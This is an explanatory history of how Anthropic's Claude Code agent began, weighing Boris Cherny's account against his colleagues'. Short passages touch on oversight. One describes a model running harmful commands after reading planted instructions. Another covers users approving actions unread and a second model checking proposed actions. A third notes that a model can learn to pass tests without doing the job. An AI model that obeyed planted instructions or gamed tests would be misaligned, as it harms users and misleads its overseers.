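# Boris Cherny's Account of How Claude Code Began

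## What Claude Code is and who has told the story of its origin

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A programmer starts it in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to the computer, and describes a task in ordinary language. The program then reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a research preview, an early public version the company hoped to learn from, and that May as a supported product. Gergely Orosz reported in *How Claude Code is built* (2025) that by September 2025 it was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million.

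Boris Cherny, the engineer who wrote the first prototype in the autumn of 2024, usually describes Claude Code's origin as an accident. He built a small program to learn how to use Anthropic's models from his own code, then found that colleagues were using it. Other people at Anthropic start the story in 2021, with years of research on models that could write code, and describe a company that was already looking for a coding product. Much of the two accounts is compatible, but they differ on how accidental the tool was and how much of its success came from the program rather than the models behind it. How fast the tool spread inside the company also needs checking, since most of the figures come from the people who built it.

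### How the program works

Claude Code is a fairly small program that runs on the user's computer. The Claude model runs elsewhere, and the program sends it text and receives its answers through an API.

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next. Ko's notes from a public talk, *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (2026), record Cherny's shorter definition of an agent as a chatbot that can use tools. If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, the program passes the request to the model, which replies with a tool call, perhaps a search for the file that contains the test. The program runs the search and sends back the results. The model may then ask to read the file, change a passage and run the test again. If the test still fails, the model can try something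 else. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the cycle ends when Claude returns a final answer instead of another tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this work into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results), which blend into one another in practice.

The bash tool does much of this. Bash is a program that interprets terminal commands, and the tool lets the model run them on the user's computer. The model can use the tool to run tests, search folders or operate almost any other program the user has installed. A model can do serious work with very few tools. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering problems, it gave them only a bash tool and a tool that edits files by replacing one string of text with another, according to the notes to Anthropic's *Claude 4*.

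Commands that run on the user's own machine can do damage, such as deleting files. The team considered confining the program to a virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, but decided against it to keep the product simple. Instead, the user must give permission before the program acts. Gergely Orosz calls this permissions system the most complex part of a product that is otherwise a thin layer of code around the model.

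Claude Code began as a command-line interface (CLI), a program that people use by typing, with no graphical window. In an early interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Cherny explained that this form has a practical advantage because programmers can combine Claude Code with other terminal programs into larger routines, as they have long done with small terminal programs. He gave the example of a project with a thousand violations of its style rules. A user could start a thousand copies of Claude, have each fix one violation, and receive the results as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging.

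### AI coding tools in autumn 2024

When Cherny began, most programmers who used AI did so inside an IDE, the editor in which they usually wrote code. The model completed the line under the cursor or answered questions in a panel beside the file. Between 2021 and 2024 most tools did little more than suggest a few lines at a time, according to *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*. According to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese write-up of one of Cherny's later talks, the models could already write whole functions and files, but the products around them seldom let them read a codebase, change files or use the terminal.

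Coding tools that ran in the terminal and agents that worked in a loop both existed before Cherny wrote his prototype. He was therefore too sweeping when he told the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that the coding products of the time "were all IDEs or IDE extensions". Aider, an open-source program for editing code with a language model, already ran in the terminal, and the hosts of Latent Space credit it as the first successful command-line coding tool. John Yang and colleagues had published the SWE-agent paper earlier in 2024. Their system let a language model search, edit and test a code repository through commands designed for it, so that it could try to fix real bugs. Anthropic's staff also had Clide, a slow and awkward internal command-line tool.

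His description does fit the commercial market better. In the spring of 2025, Latent Space sorted the field into four groups, and the AI editors still came first, with Cursor alone valued at $9 billion. The other groups were website-like platforms that build an app from a description, "teammate" agents such as Devin that take a task and return a pull request, and command-line agents, including Aider, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Users of the command-line agents paid for the text the model processed, which came to about $6 a day for an active Claude Code user, while Cursor charged $20 a month.

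Cherny gave Newton two explanations for why the products of 2024 stayed inside the editor. One was that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not yet good enough for more than "fancy autocomplete". The other was what he calls product overhang, meaning things a model can already do that no product yet lets it do. At the museum talk, Ko heard him give the example of a model that could write a whole function or file but sat behind an interface that mainly completed the next line. Both explanations may hold for different tasks, but they are in tension because they suggest different reasons for Claude Code's later success, and Cherny has used both.

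### Cherny and the main dates

Cherny was a principal engineer at Meta, where he worked on Instagram's server architecture and code quality. 虎嗅网 reports that he spent nearly seven years at the company. He joined Anthropic in September 2024 as a member of Labs, a small team for trying out new products, which he compared to Bell Labs in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). He was the head of Claude Code as of September 2026, the date of the Computer History Museum's *In Conversation with Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code*.

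The month of Cherny's arrival is not in dispute, but the date of his first prototype is a little uncertain. Gergely Orosz puts the internal release in November 2024, "two months after the first prototype", which points to September. But he also writes that Cherny built his prototypes with "Claude 3.6". The developer and blogger Willison (2025) explained in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that this was users' nickname for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out only in October. Cherny may have had the model before its public release, or someone may have confused work done in September with work done in October. The safest date is September or October 2024.

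The account of the go-ahead for a public product comes from a single source, *The Making of Claude Code*, a history that Anthropic published on 7 July 2026. A detailed Chinese summary, 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026; roughly, "Told by those who were there: how Claude Code was forged"), appeared a day later. The public releases are better documented. Willison wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code on the day they appeared, and the Claude 4 announcement, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), is dated.

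| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cherny joins Anthropic's Labs team | Platformer; 字母榜 |
| September or October 2024 | Cherny writes the first prototype | Gergely Orosz |
| November 2024 | The team releases a version for daily use inside Anthropic | Gergely Orosz |
| December 2024 | Anthropic gives the project the go-ahead | 字母榜 |
| 24 February 2025 | Research preview, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Willison |
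| 22 May 2025 | General availability, with Claude 4 | Anthropic |

According to 字母榜, Cherny's prototype was called Claude CLI and was renamed Claude Code only around the February release. In interviews, he and his colleagues often use the later name for every version, including the one staff tried in November. Programmers call that kind of internal trial dogfooding, which means that a company uses its own unfinished product in daily work.

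### The tellings

Cherny has told the story in podcasts, newsletters and public talks, sometimes with colleagues beside him. The main occasions, in order, are these:

- Spring 2025: Cherny and Cat Wu, the product manager for Claude Code, on the Latent Space podcast. The tool was still a research preview, so this is the telling closest to the events. Asked whether there had been a plan, Cherny answered that "there was no master plan".
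- September 2025: Cherny, Wu and Sid Bidasaria, the project's second engineer, in Gergely Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer.
- Cherny and Wu again, on *AI and I*, a podcast from the publication Every.
- February 2026: Cherny on Lenny's Podcast and in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*. A summary of the Y Combinator interview, Stellar Moments' *Inside Claude Code* (2026), carries the date 17 February and has a section headed "The Accidental Origin Story".
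- 4 March 2026: Cherny with Orosz once more, this time on a podcast, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026).
- Around May 2026: Cherny with Newton for Platformer. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.
- 7 July 2026: Anthropic's *The Making of Claude Code*, with Cherny as one voice among many.
- 23 September 2026: Cherny in conversation with the curator David C. Brock at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California.

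Cherny's colleagues have less often spoken about Claude Code without him. Adam Wolff, the first manager of the Claude Code team, described the team's working methods in a talk at a 2025 software conference in San Francisco, published as *Engineering at AI Speed*.

Nearly all these people worked at Anthropic when they spoke, and most of them worked on Claude Code. They have inside knowledge, but they also have an interest in making the product look good, and a story of happy accident is good publicity for an engineering team. Anthropic's history has the widest range of witnesses, including researchers who were there years before Cherny, though the company compiled and published it. Two of those witnesses were outside users: Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, and Jarred Sumner, the founder of the JavaScript toolmaker Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. Their testimony,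 as 字母榜 relates it, is about the released tool, so it cannot settle what happened inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2024.

The other difficulty is that these accounts rely on memory. The Latent Space interview took place about half a year after the internal release, while the museum talk came two years after Cherny joined Anthropic, when he had already told the story on many stages. The accounts already differ on small facts. Gergely Orosz writes that Bidasaria joined Anthropic in November 2024 and came across an early version of the tool, but according to 字母榜's summary of the history, Bidasaria joined Labs in August, a month before Cherny. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on any one speaker for the order of events.

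Some evidence dates from the time. Cherny told Platformer that he had recorded a video of an early demonstration, posted it to colleagues on the company's Slack, and recently given it to a computer museum. He has also described an internal chart of daily users, which he watched climb almost vertically for days. The video can show what the prototype did, but the public has only the numbers that Anthropic's staff have chosen to quote for how many people used it and how soon.

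## Cherny's account: a small experiment that colleagues began to use

Cherny joined Anthropic with a loose brief to prototype what might come next, according to *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a write-up by the start-up campus Station F of a talk he gave there. He tried several things in his first weeks, including product work. For a while he worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, because he thinks engineers should understand the layer beneath the one they build on. He had never used Anthropic's public API, and he told The Pragmatic Engineer that he wanted to learn it by writing something small.

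Cherny wrote a chatbot that ran in the terminal. The user typed a question, and the program passed it to Claude and printed the answer as text. A terminal program needs no windows, buttons or web page, so this was the easiest thing he could make, and he told Platformer that it took "a couple of days". In the history that Anthropic published in July 2026, as summarized in 字母榜's *亲历者讲述* (2026), he also says it took about two days and guesses that Claude Code could now do it in two minutes.

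Cherny had no special attachment to terminals. He told Y Combinator that he wrote his own code in VS Code, a graphical editor, and had expected the terminal to be only a starting point. In the spring of 2025 he gave Latent Space a more strategic reason for using one: a bare program gives the user raw access to the model, and a team that builds little around the model can wait for it to improve. That is a good reason for keeping the terminal once the tool had users and a team, but a less convincing explanation of why one engineer chose it for a two-day exercise. In later interviews, Cherny says simply that he did not want to build an interface.

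### The music question

The chatbot was only somewhat useful, so Cherny gave the model a tool. He told Y Combinator that he picked the bash tool because it was the example in Anthropic's documentation. He copied the example into TypeScript, the programming language he was using, without knowing what the model would do with it. He had the model read a file, which worked. Then he asked it what music he was listening to.

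Claude answered by writing a short script in AppleScript, a language for controlling programs on a Mac. The script checked what was playing in Cherny's music player, and Claude told him. Cherny had not built a music feature or explained how to find the answer. He did not know AppleScript, and he told Platformer that he would never have thought of writing code to answer that question.

The steps below, including the likely command, are a reconstruction based on how agent loops work, not a record of the original session.

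1. The program sends Claude the question, along with a description of one tool called bash, which takes a line of text and runs it as a terminal command.
2. Claude has no view of the Mac and cannot answer yet. It returns a tool call, asking the program to run `osascript -e 'tell application "Music" to get name of current track'`. (`osascript` is the Mac command that runs AppleScript.)
3. The program runs that command on Cherny's computer, and the music player returns the title of the song.
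4. The program adds the title to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to Claude again, because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls.
5. Claude replies with a sentence naming the song. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

If the music player had been closed, step 3 would have produced an error message, and Claude could have tried a different player on the next pass. Nothing in the loop is specific to music, and a request to fix a failing test would start the same steps.

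Cherny saw the episode as an example of product overhang. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that most developers at the time used a model as a component to fill a gap in an ordinary program, such as an editor that completes the current line. He came to think that developers should give the model tools and let it work out how to use them. The demonstration partly supports him, since he had added only a tool and a loop to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had not improved the model itself. In August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), he was still telling start-up founders that their opportunity lay in removing designs that get in the model's way.

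The demo showed that Claude could choose a sensible use for a general tool without instructions. But fetching a song title takes one line of script, and the demo did not test whether Claude could do the much harder job of changing a large codebase without breaking it.

### Different versions of the demo

Cherny has told the music story in several ways, and the versions disagree about what the program could do at the time.

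| Telling | How Claude dealt with the music question | What Cherny added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Space, spring 2025 | Looked at what was playing and reacted to it; he also had it explain screenshots of his video player | Access to the terminal and the ability to code |
| Gergely Orosz, September 2025 | Through AppleScript, before the program had wider use of the terminal | More terminal capabilities, after a conversation with Cat Wu |
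| The Pragmatic Engineer, March 2026 | Wrote AppleScript and ran it with the bash tool | A tool for editing files |
| Platformer, about May 2026 | Wrote AppleScript | Not specified |
| 字母榜, July 2026 | Took a screenshot of Apple Music and read it | Not specified |

The switch from AppleScript to a screenshot is the most obvious difference but probably the least important. Cherny told Platformer that there were "a couple of versions" of the demo, so both may have happened.

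The order in which he added the tools matters more. If Claude had the whole terminal available and chose AppleScript on its own, the result was as surprising as Cherny says. But his account to Gergely Orosz suggests that he connected the program to AppleScript first and opened up the rest of the terminal later. In that case Claude used the one tool it had, which is less remarkable. It would also mean that terminal access, which made the program useful for coding, came out of a conversation with a colleague who was already studying how agents use computers. In the earliest account, on Latent Space, terminal access also comes after the music experiments. The neater version, in which he gives Claude bash, asks about the music and is astonished, comes from interviews in 2026.

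Cherny says the video went to a computer museum, and he calls it "a weird historical artifact." It should show which version he posted to his colleagues.

### Why the program asks permission

In step 3 above, the program runs a command that the model wrote, using the user's permissions. A command that deletes a folder reaches the program in the same form as one that reads a song title. Claude might write a harmful command because it misunderstood the request or read a file in which someone had planted misleading instructions.

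The permission prompt pauses the process between steps 2 and 3. The model can propose any action, but a person has to approve it before it runs on the computer.

Asking users to approve actions is slow, and it is safe only as long as they read what they are approving. Within a few months of the February 2025 release, the team had added an auto-accept setting. Wu told Latent Space that many users had come to trust the tool and wanted it to edit files and run tests while they did something else. Others presumably kept clicking yes without looking. By May 2026 Cherny was calling this approval fatigue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), and Anthropic had introduced an Auto Mode in which a second Claude checks proposed actions in place of the user. He said Auto Mode proved safer than a tired human in testing, though Anthropic ran the tests itself.

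### From a Slack post to half of engineering

When Cherny posted the demo on Anthropic's Slack, it drew two or three reactions. According to 字母榜, he later admitted that nobody, including him, really understood what it was.

The next day Cherny walked into the office and found Robert Boyce, an engineer who sat across from him, using the program to write code. Boyce's screen showed the red and green lines that mark deleted and added code. Boyce may have been working on Claude's desktop app. Cherny told Y Combinator he had protested that the program was only a prototype and not ready.

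This is the best moment in the story, but its timing is hard to reconcile with the rest. A program that could only identify songs would have been no use to Boyce. Either it could already change files when Cherny posted it, or he has combined two events some weeks apart. The second is quite possible, because he told Latent Space he added the ability to code "at some point" after the first experiments. Neither possibility undermines the central claim that a colleague began doing real work with the program before Cherny thought it was ready.

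Cherny stopped treating the program as an exercise. He worked on it on nights and weekends, and by October he was giving it almost all his attention. Every week he asked Raphael Lee, who ran engineering in Labs, for more engineers. Meanwhile, the program spread first to the people sitting around him and then to what he calls "the next layer of the onion". Wu was using it to chart data and sent him so much feedback that he asked for her as product manager.

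The team released a version for daily use inside Anthropic in November 2024. Gergely Orosz reports that around 20% of engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth.

Anthropic's leaders discussed the near-vertical chart of daily users when they met to decide whether to launch the tool publicly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to know how use had grown so fast. Bloomberg quotes Cherny as recalling the question as, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?" Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that he answered no, and that people "vote with their feet".

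### How much the adoption figures prove

Reaching half a department in five days is very fast for any internal tool. But Gergely Orosz gives percentages of "engineering" without a headcount, so half could mean several dozen people or several hundred. He also does not define use, so someone who opened the program once might count the same as someone who worked in it all afternoon.

People could well have used the tool every day while still writing most of their code by hand. Cherny told Y Combinator that the model was not yet very good at coding and that he mainly used the tool to run git, the program that tracks changes to code. Others used it to operate servers. The first common coding task was writing unit tests, small checks on single pieces of a program, where mistakes did little harm.

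The starting point is also uncertain. Cherny says the prototype had been spreading for weeks before November, so some of the 20% on the first day may have been existing users who moved to the new version. That would make the launch look more dramatic than it was. It would not count against the tool, since those people had adopted it even earlier and with less encouragement.

The vertical chart adds little to the percentages, because both probably describe the same event. Any tool that spreads from a small group of testers to half of engineering within a week will produce a nearly vertical line on a chart covering several months. Casey Newton's mention of the five-day figure in his Platformer interview with Cherny isn't separate confirmation either, because he introduced it as something he had read.

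Amodei's question is more useful. If Cherny remembers it correctly, there was no order from the top to use the tool, because the chief executive would have known about one. The question also suggests that the growth looked unusual to someone who had seen other internal tools come and go. Employees may still have felt softer pressures, such as a wish to support a colleague's project or to be seen trying the company's newest thing.

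Claude Code was also easier for Anthropic's engineers to adopt than for outside users. The engineers did not have to pay for it, and Cherny told Latent Space that some staff ran up thousands of dollars a day on automated jobs, so their enthusiasm does not show that the tool was worth its price. They also sat near the people who made it. Cherny had built in automatic updates early on, and according to 字母榜, a colleague who reported a fault could have a corrected version within minutes. The first outside testers did not get fixes this quickly, and Wu recalls that many of them liked the idea but found the product full of bugs.

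Even inside the company, the response was uneven. Tristan Hume, who worked on making code run faster on specialised chips, found the early tool too weak for most of his work, which depended on a lot of context and on systems with no public documentation. Cherny said in the spring of 2025 that Anthropic's engineers, himself included, also used competing tools, so the staff who adopted Claude Code had alternatives.

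Later figures suggest that people kept using it. Gergely Orosz reports that by September 2025, more than 80% of the Anthropic engineers who wrote code were using Claude Code day to day. A novelty does not usually last ten months, so this is better evidence of usefulness than the first five days. It does not show how useful the tool was in November 2024, however, because both the models and the program had improved since then. Engineering headcount had also roughly doubled around the time the whole department adopted the tool, so many of the people in the 80% had joined when it was already the normal way to work. The same caution applies to Cherny's statement in March 2026 that daily use among technical staff was close to 100%.

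The other figure from September 2025 is a 67% rise in Anthropic's pull requests as its engineering team doubled. Gergely Orosz clearly means a rise per engineer, since he says that this average would normally fall during such rapid hiring and that here it went up. The total therefore rose to more than three times its earlier level. The wording could also describe a 67% rise in the total, which would mean that each engineer was producing about 17% less.

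Cherny credits Claude Code, which probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the 67% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no group of similar engineers working without the tool. Better models and changes in the kind of work being done would also affect the figure. Pull requests also don't represent a fixed amount of work. Cherny says his own range from a few lines to several thousand, and a tool that makes them easy to produce may encourage people to submit more and smaller ones. At Meta he had worked on studies that tried to separate the causes of engineers' productivity, which this comparison does not do.

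By May 2026 he was citing a larger number, an increase of about 250% in the code each Anthropic engineer produced, with no loss of quality. This figure measures code rather than pull requests, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier ones. It is also a weaker measure of useful work, because a model can write a long solution about as easily as a short one.

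## His colleagues' account: a tool that earlier research had prepared

The history that Anthropic published in July 2026 begins earlier than Cherny's story of a new employee who wanted to learn an interface. It starts in 2021, when the company was new and Cherny was still at Meta. 字母榜's summary of it follows several people who were working on coding models long before he arrived. If they remember correctly, Anthropic's researchers had been trying for about three years to produce the behaviour that surprised him in the autumn of 2024.

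### Teaching a model to write and run code

Dawn Drain joined Anthropic in 2021, and her main project for the first three years was building a model that could write code at least as well as she could. The model started with single functions, which very often failed their tests. The researchers then split the task into easier parts, changed the training, studied the failures and tried again.

Anthropic's first attempt at a product was also for programmers. Ben Mann, a co-founder, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic built a coding assistant as an extension to VS Code. Users chatted with the assistant, which offered several answers to each question. It could not look through a project or run the tests, so the programmer still had to do most of the work.

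A model that only writes code cannot check whether the code runs. Drain and her colleagues in reinforcement learning therefore connected the model to a persistent command line inside a container, a sealed-off space for running programs. The command line needed to be persistent because most jobs take several commands. A model might move into a project's folder, set an option and then run the tests. If every command opened a new session, the tests would run from the starting folder without the option set. In a session that stays open, each command builds on the last, and the model can read the output in between. The researchers also had to handle commands that ran past their time limit, since an endless loop could hold up the training.

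By 2023 a team around a researcher whom 字母榜 calls only Shauna was giving models a bash tool and the ability to search files. These and the persistent command line were most of the parts Cherny's prototype would need a year later.

According to Drain, Anthropic had been training its models to run commands and respond to the results, which makes the music demo less mysterious. Recalling those first experiments on the podcast *AI and I*, Cherny said that "the model just wants to use tools", and it could easily have looked that way to an engineer who had only used autocomplete. Training is a plainer explanation, but the link is likely rather than documented, because nobody has said exactly which of this training went into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Cherny used. It also doesn't explain everything about the demo, since nobody is known to have trained the model to find out what an engineer was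 listening to.

Changing existing code was a separate problem. A model can write a new function on a blank page, but in a real project it has to say which lines should go, which should replace them and where. Programmers record such changes in a diff. A small one, in a common format, looks like this:

```
@@ -12,2 +12,2 @@
 def total(prices):
-    return sum(prices)
+    return round(sum(prices), 2)
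```

The first line gives the location, which is two lines starting at line 12 in both the old file and the new one. The unmarked line stays, and the line with a plus sign replaces the line with a minus sign. A person can follow this even if the numbers are slightly wrong, but a program that applies the change may reject it if the model has miscounted the lines or misquoted the old text. Language models produce text a fragment at a time and are prone to both mistakes. Drain joked that she had spent an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs.

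With the string-replacement tool that Anthropic used in its Claude 4 tests, the model didn't need to count lines, but it still had to make a precise change in the right place. Drain's group had been working on that problem well before Cherny saw the red and green lines on Robert Boyce's screen.

### Clide

Clide brought some of this research to Anthropic's own programmers. It was a command-line tool, and its users had to type long strings of options that 字母榜 likens to magic spells. Cherny said on *AI and I* that it was a heavy Python program that took about a minute to start because it had to index the code first. Shauna called it clunky but far ahead of its time.

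Drain once used Clide to answer a question about an entire folder, which held far more text than a model could take in at once. Clide divided the job among a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, ran them in parallel and collected their answers. Colleagues who saw her do things like this asked how she knew about such tools, so Clide was evidently not well known in the office. The first Haiku model came out in March 2024, so this probably happened only months before Cherny joined.

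Adam Wolff, later the first manager of the Claude Code team, added an early agent feature to Clide that could look at a half-finished change and work out what the programmer was trying to do. He jumped for joy in the kitchen when it first worked. Clide had no bash tool then, although researchers had been giving models one since 2023. Anthropic had most of the pieces of a coding agent but had not combined them in a program its own staff would want to use every day.

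| Program or system | Where people used it | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant, 2022 | VS Code | Suggest several answers to a question |
| Research systems, by 2023 | Training and experiments | Run commands, read the output and search files |
| Clide, before Cherny's prototype | Terminal, with a slow start and complicated commands | Write changes and divide work among many models; no bash tool at first |
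| Cherny's prototype, autumn 2024 | Terminal | Run commands in a loop, and later edit files |

Wolff was also helping Cherny settle in at Anthropic. When Cherny wrote his first pull request by hand, Wolff rejected it and told him to use Clide. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) opens its interview with this episode and stresses that there was nothing wrong with the code.

Cherny pasted in the task description, and Clide produced a change of five or ten lines. In 字母榜's version, Clide wrote the complete pull request and seemed to him like technology from the future. On *AI and I*, however, he said that Clide took about five minutes and that he had to fix part of the result. He was still astonished, and began to think that a programmer might not need an IDE.

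In the same interview, Cherny said that after making a small chat program to try out the API, he thought he might "build a little Clyde" (the transcript's spelling of Clide). This is the best evidence for his colleagues' account because it comes from Cherny himself, whose own story it complicates. He still began the prototype to learn the API, but by the time he turned it into an agent, he had already seen one work in a terminal and was trying to make something like it.

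### Labs and the search for a coding agent

Mann began putting Labs together in January 2024. He had noticed a gap in the market, since nobody had yet made an AI coding agent that could really do the work. When Cherny joined in September, Labs put him to work in this area.

Cherny first wanted to build a tool for checking code, a small, well-defined part of what a full agent would do. Mann told him to forget the small version and try something big. According to 字母榜, Cherny recalls that his first reaction was to learn how to use Anthropic's API.

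Cherny usually says that he was experimenting with the API out of curiosity and was surprised when a coding tool came out of it. In 字母榜's version, Mann, a founder, had just urged him to build an ambitious coding product, and he started by learning the API. Both could be true, since engineers often begin a large assignment by experimenting. But 字母榜 is paraphrasing memories nearly two years old, and may have made Mann's advice and the experiment seem more closely connected than they were. Cherny has also said that he tried several other things in his first weeks, which suggests that he didn't have to follow a specification.

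Mann also worked on the program after giving this advice. Cat Wu told Latent Space that the original team was "Boris, Sid. And Ben." The later history reduces Mann's share to "a little bit". Bloomberg calls the tool a side project, which is fair if it refers to Cherny's nights and weekends but misleading if it suggests that the project was unrelated to his job.

Wu's part is harder to judge. If a conversation with her led Cherny to open up the terminal, as he told Gergely Orosz, she deserves part of the credit for making the prototype useful to programmers. No other account gives the conversation as much weight, and there is no record of what she said. On *AI and I*, Wu called Cherny the product's visionary and said she played more of a supporting role. Cherny replied that she was being humble and had a large part in the product's direction.

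### Accident or plan

Cherny told Latent Space in the spring of 2025 that there had been no master plan, and on *AI and I* he said the tool was "not intentional at all". This is hard to reconcile with a team whose founder was looking for a coding agent. The obvious way to reconcile them is that Anthropic had planned to build a coding agent but had not planned what form it would take.

Cherny has come close to saying this himself. He told Y Combinator that the tool was "so accidental", then immediately added that coding had been Anthropic's bet for a long time. He also said that nobody had asked for the particular product he built. According to an unsigned summary of the interview by Stellar Moments, the Labs team vaguely knew that it wanted a coding product.

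The compromise explains the aim well, but it overstates how much the accident shaped the tool's form. Cherny chose the terminal because it saved him from building an interface, but Clide already ran there and had made him doubt that programmers needed an editor at all.

The terminal program seems to have become the product without anyone planning it. Cherny had expected the terminal to be only a starting point, and the first reaction on Slack gave no sign that the program would catch on. Dario Amodei does not seem to have expected it either. Bloomberg reports that the early enthusiasm surprised him, which would be odd if he had ordered a terminal agent and expected it to spread.

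The work that followed was also fairly improvised, though a company can work this way and still be quite deliberate about its goal. Wu said on *AI and I* that many of Claude Code's features had come from engineers on the team rather than from a plan, and Cherny credited Sid Bidasaria with its to-do lists and sub-agents (extra copies of the model that take on parts of a job). Even Wolff, whose work on Clide makes him a good source for the view that earlier research prepared the tool, built his 2025 conference talk around the value of trying features on colleagues and quickly removing those that fail.

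Hindsight is also a problem. Anthropic compiled its history after Claude Code had succeeded, and people can always find precursors to a successful product. Labs also produced the desktop app and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data). If one of those had been the surprise hit, Anthropic might have left Clide out of its history and emphasized something else. The 2022 coding assistant helps correct for this, since it shows that Anthropic could be interested in coding for years without producing anything like Claude Code.

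Even so, the colleagues' account of the causes is more convincing. Without Cherny's prototype, Anthropic would probably still have released a coding agent, because Mann wanted one and the researchers had already worked out most of the parts. It is much less likely that the agent would have been a bare terminal program or ready by February 2025.

### Did it come from safety research?

Anthropic says its main concern is AI safety, and Cherny ties Claude Code to that purpose. He told Y Combinator that Anthropic had long believed the path to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) ran through coding. AGI usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He said the company first teaches a model to code, then to use tools, and then to use computers. He cited the three Labs products as a sign that it had followed this route.

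These steps explain how a model becomes more capable, but not why it should become safer. One possible reason is that code is easier to check than most of what a model produces, because a test can show whether it runs. That would help researchers notice failures, although a model can also learn to pass a test without doing the job properly.

Another, more convincing argument is that a company learns things from its own products that it could not learn in the laboratory. 虎嗅网's summary of a May 2026 interview with Cherny includes the point that Anthropic's products give its safety research something direct to work with. An agent that runs commands on people's computers can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot, and Anthropic learned from Claude Code's users how readily tired people approve whatever a program proposes. But the company learned this by having the product, so this does little to explain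 where the product came from.

The earlier work looks like capability research, which enables a model to do more, rather than safety research, which tries to understand or prevent harmful behaviour. Drain's goal was a model that could code as well as she could, and the bash tool, the search tool and the lessons in writing diffs all served that goal. The container did limit the damage a faulty command could do, but any laboratory running large amounts of model-written code would want one. SWE-agent, an academic project, built similar tools to fix bugs. None of the projects that 字母榜 describes from before Cherny's arrival set out to measure whether a model would misuse its access to a computer.

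The same work could still serve both purposes. Researchers cannot study how an agent behaves with a command line until they have an agent that can use one, and a system built for training can later be used for safety tests. Drain and her colleagues may also have worked on coding because they believed the company's argument about safety. That would make safety a motive for the research, but the projects described do not support the stronger claim that Claude Code grew out of safety research.

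A further difficulty is that the tool also speeds up the development of the models. Cherny said on *AI and I* that Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code and improve the models based on what they see. 虎嗅网 reports that by May 2026 he agreed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that there was a 60% chance of models beginning to improve themselves by 2028. He expected Claude Code, which by then wrote all its own code, to become part of a cycle in which each improvement helps produce the next, and he called safety the central task. If he is right, the tool reduces the time safety researchers have for their work while also giving them more to study.

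## Why Anthropic released it, and whether the tool or the models made it succeed

By November 2024 half of Anthropic's engineers had tried the program, and Cherny was fairly sure it could succeed outside the company. Gergely Orosz reports that Anthropic debated internally whether to release it or keep it for staff.

### Keep it or release it

According to Foxxe Labs' *The Accidental Revolution*, the case for keeping the tool private was that it gave Anthropic's engineers an advantage that a public release would also give competitors. Foxxe Labs quotes Cherny as saying, "We thought it could be our secret sauce."

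Cherny wanted to release Claude Code mostly to learn from its use. He told Latent Space that the release was partly meant to find out how people use agents, and that the steep growth in internal use had convinced the team to let outsiders try the tool. Station F describes part of Labs' job as finding products that would produce the signals needed to improve the models, so Labs also had a standing interest in outside use. Cherny has argued that such products benefit safety research too. Outside users could teach the company more than colleagues could, because they would bring unfamiliar projects and worse habits, and some would try to misuse the tool.

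Keeping the tool secret might also have protected a lead of only some months, because any competitor could have used the same public API to write something similar without seeing Anthropic's version. Anthropic has still kept a smaller advantage. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, the team explains that new features go to Anthropic's staff first and reach customers only if the staff keep using them.

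In Cherny's account of the debate, neither side mentions money, although Anthropic earns revenue whenever a customer's copy of the program calls a model. Someone probably raised it, since Cherny told Latent Space that the team had been looking for signs of "product market fit", which is a commercial test.

### From prototype to product

Cherny's weekly requests to Raphael Lee for engineers brought people to the project. Lee recalls in 字母榜's summary of Anthropic's history that it took up almost all of Labs' resources. Most of the new people transferred from other teams, and a few came from outside through slow, careful hiring.

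Adam Wolff, who managed the team, wanted to keep it small because he expected a bigger team to hold more meetings, add more process and design more than the product needed. Cherny wanted to grow quickly but later conceded that the small team had helped, because a few people could not build anything elaborate and had to rely more on Claude. In the spring of 2025 he had told Latent Space that Anthropic deliberately puts as few people as possible on a new product. That may well have been the company's principle, but at the time he was apparently asking Lee for more people.

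Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer, had never built a tool for programmers. Foxxe Labs quotes him recalling that he and Cherny "could work on pretty much whatever we wanted".

The project got approval in December. Six or seven people from Labs and other teams then worked on it in a final two-week sprint. Bidasaria says many features that users still see date from those two weeks, including the login process and a way to report problems. An internal tool can do without these because colleagues already have access to the models and can complain in person.

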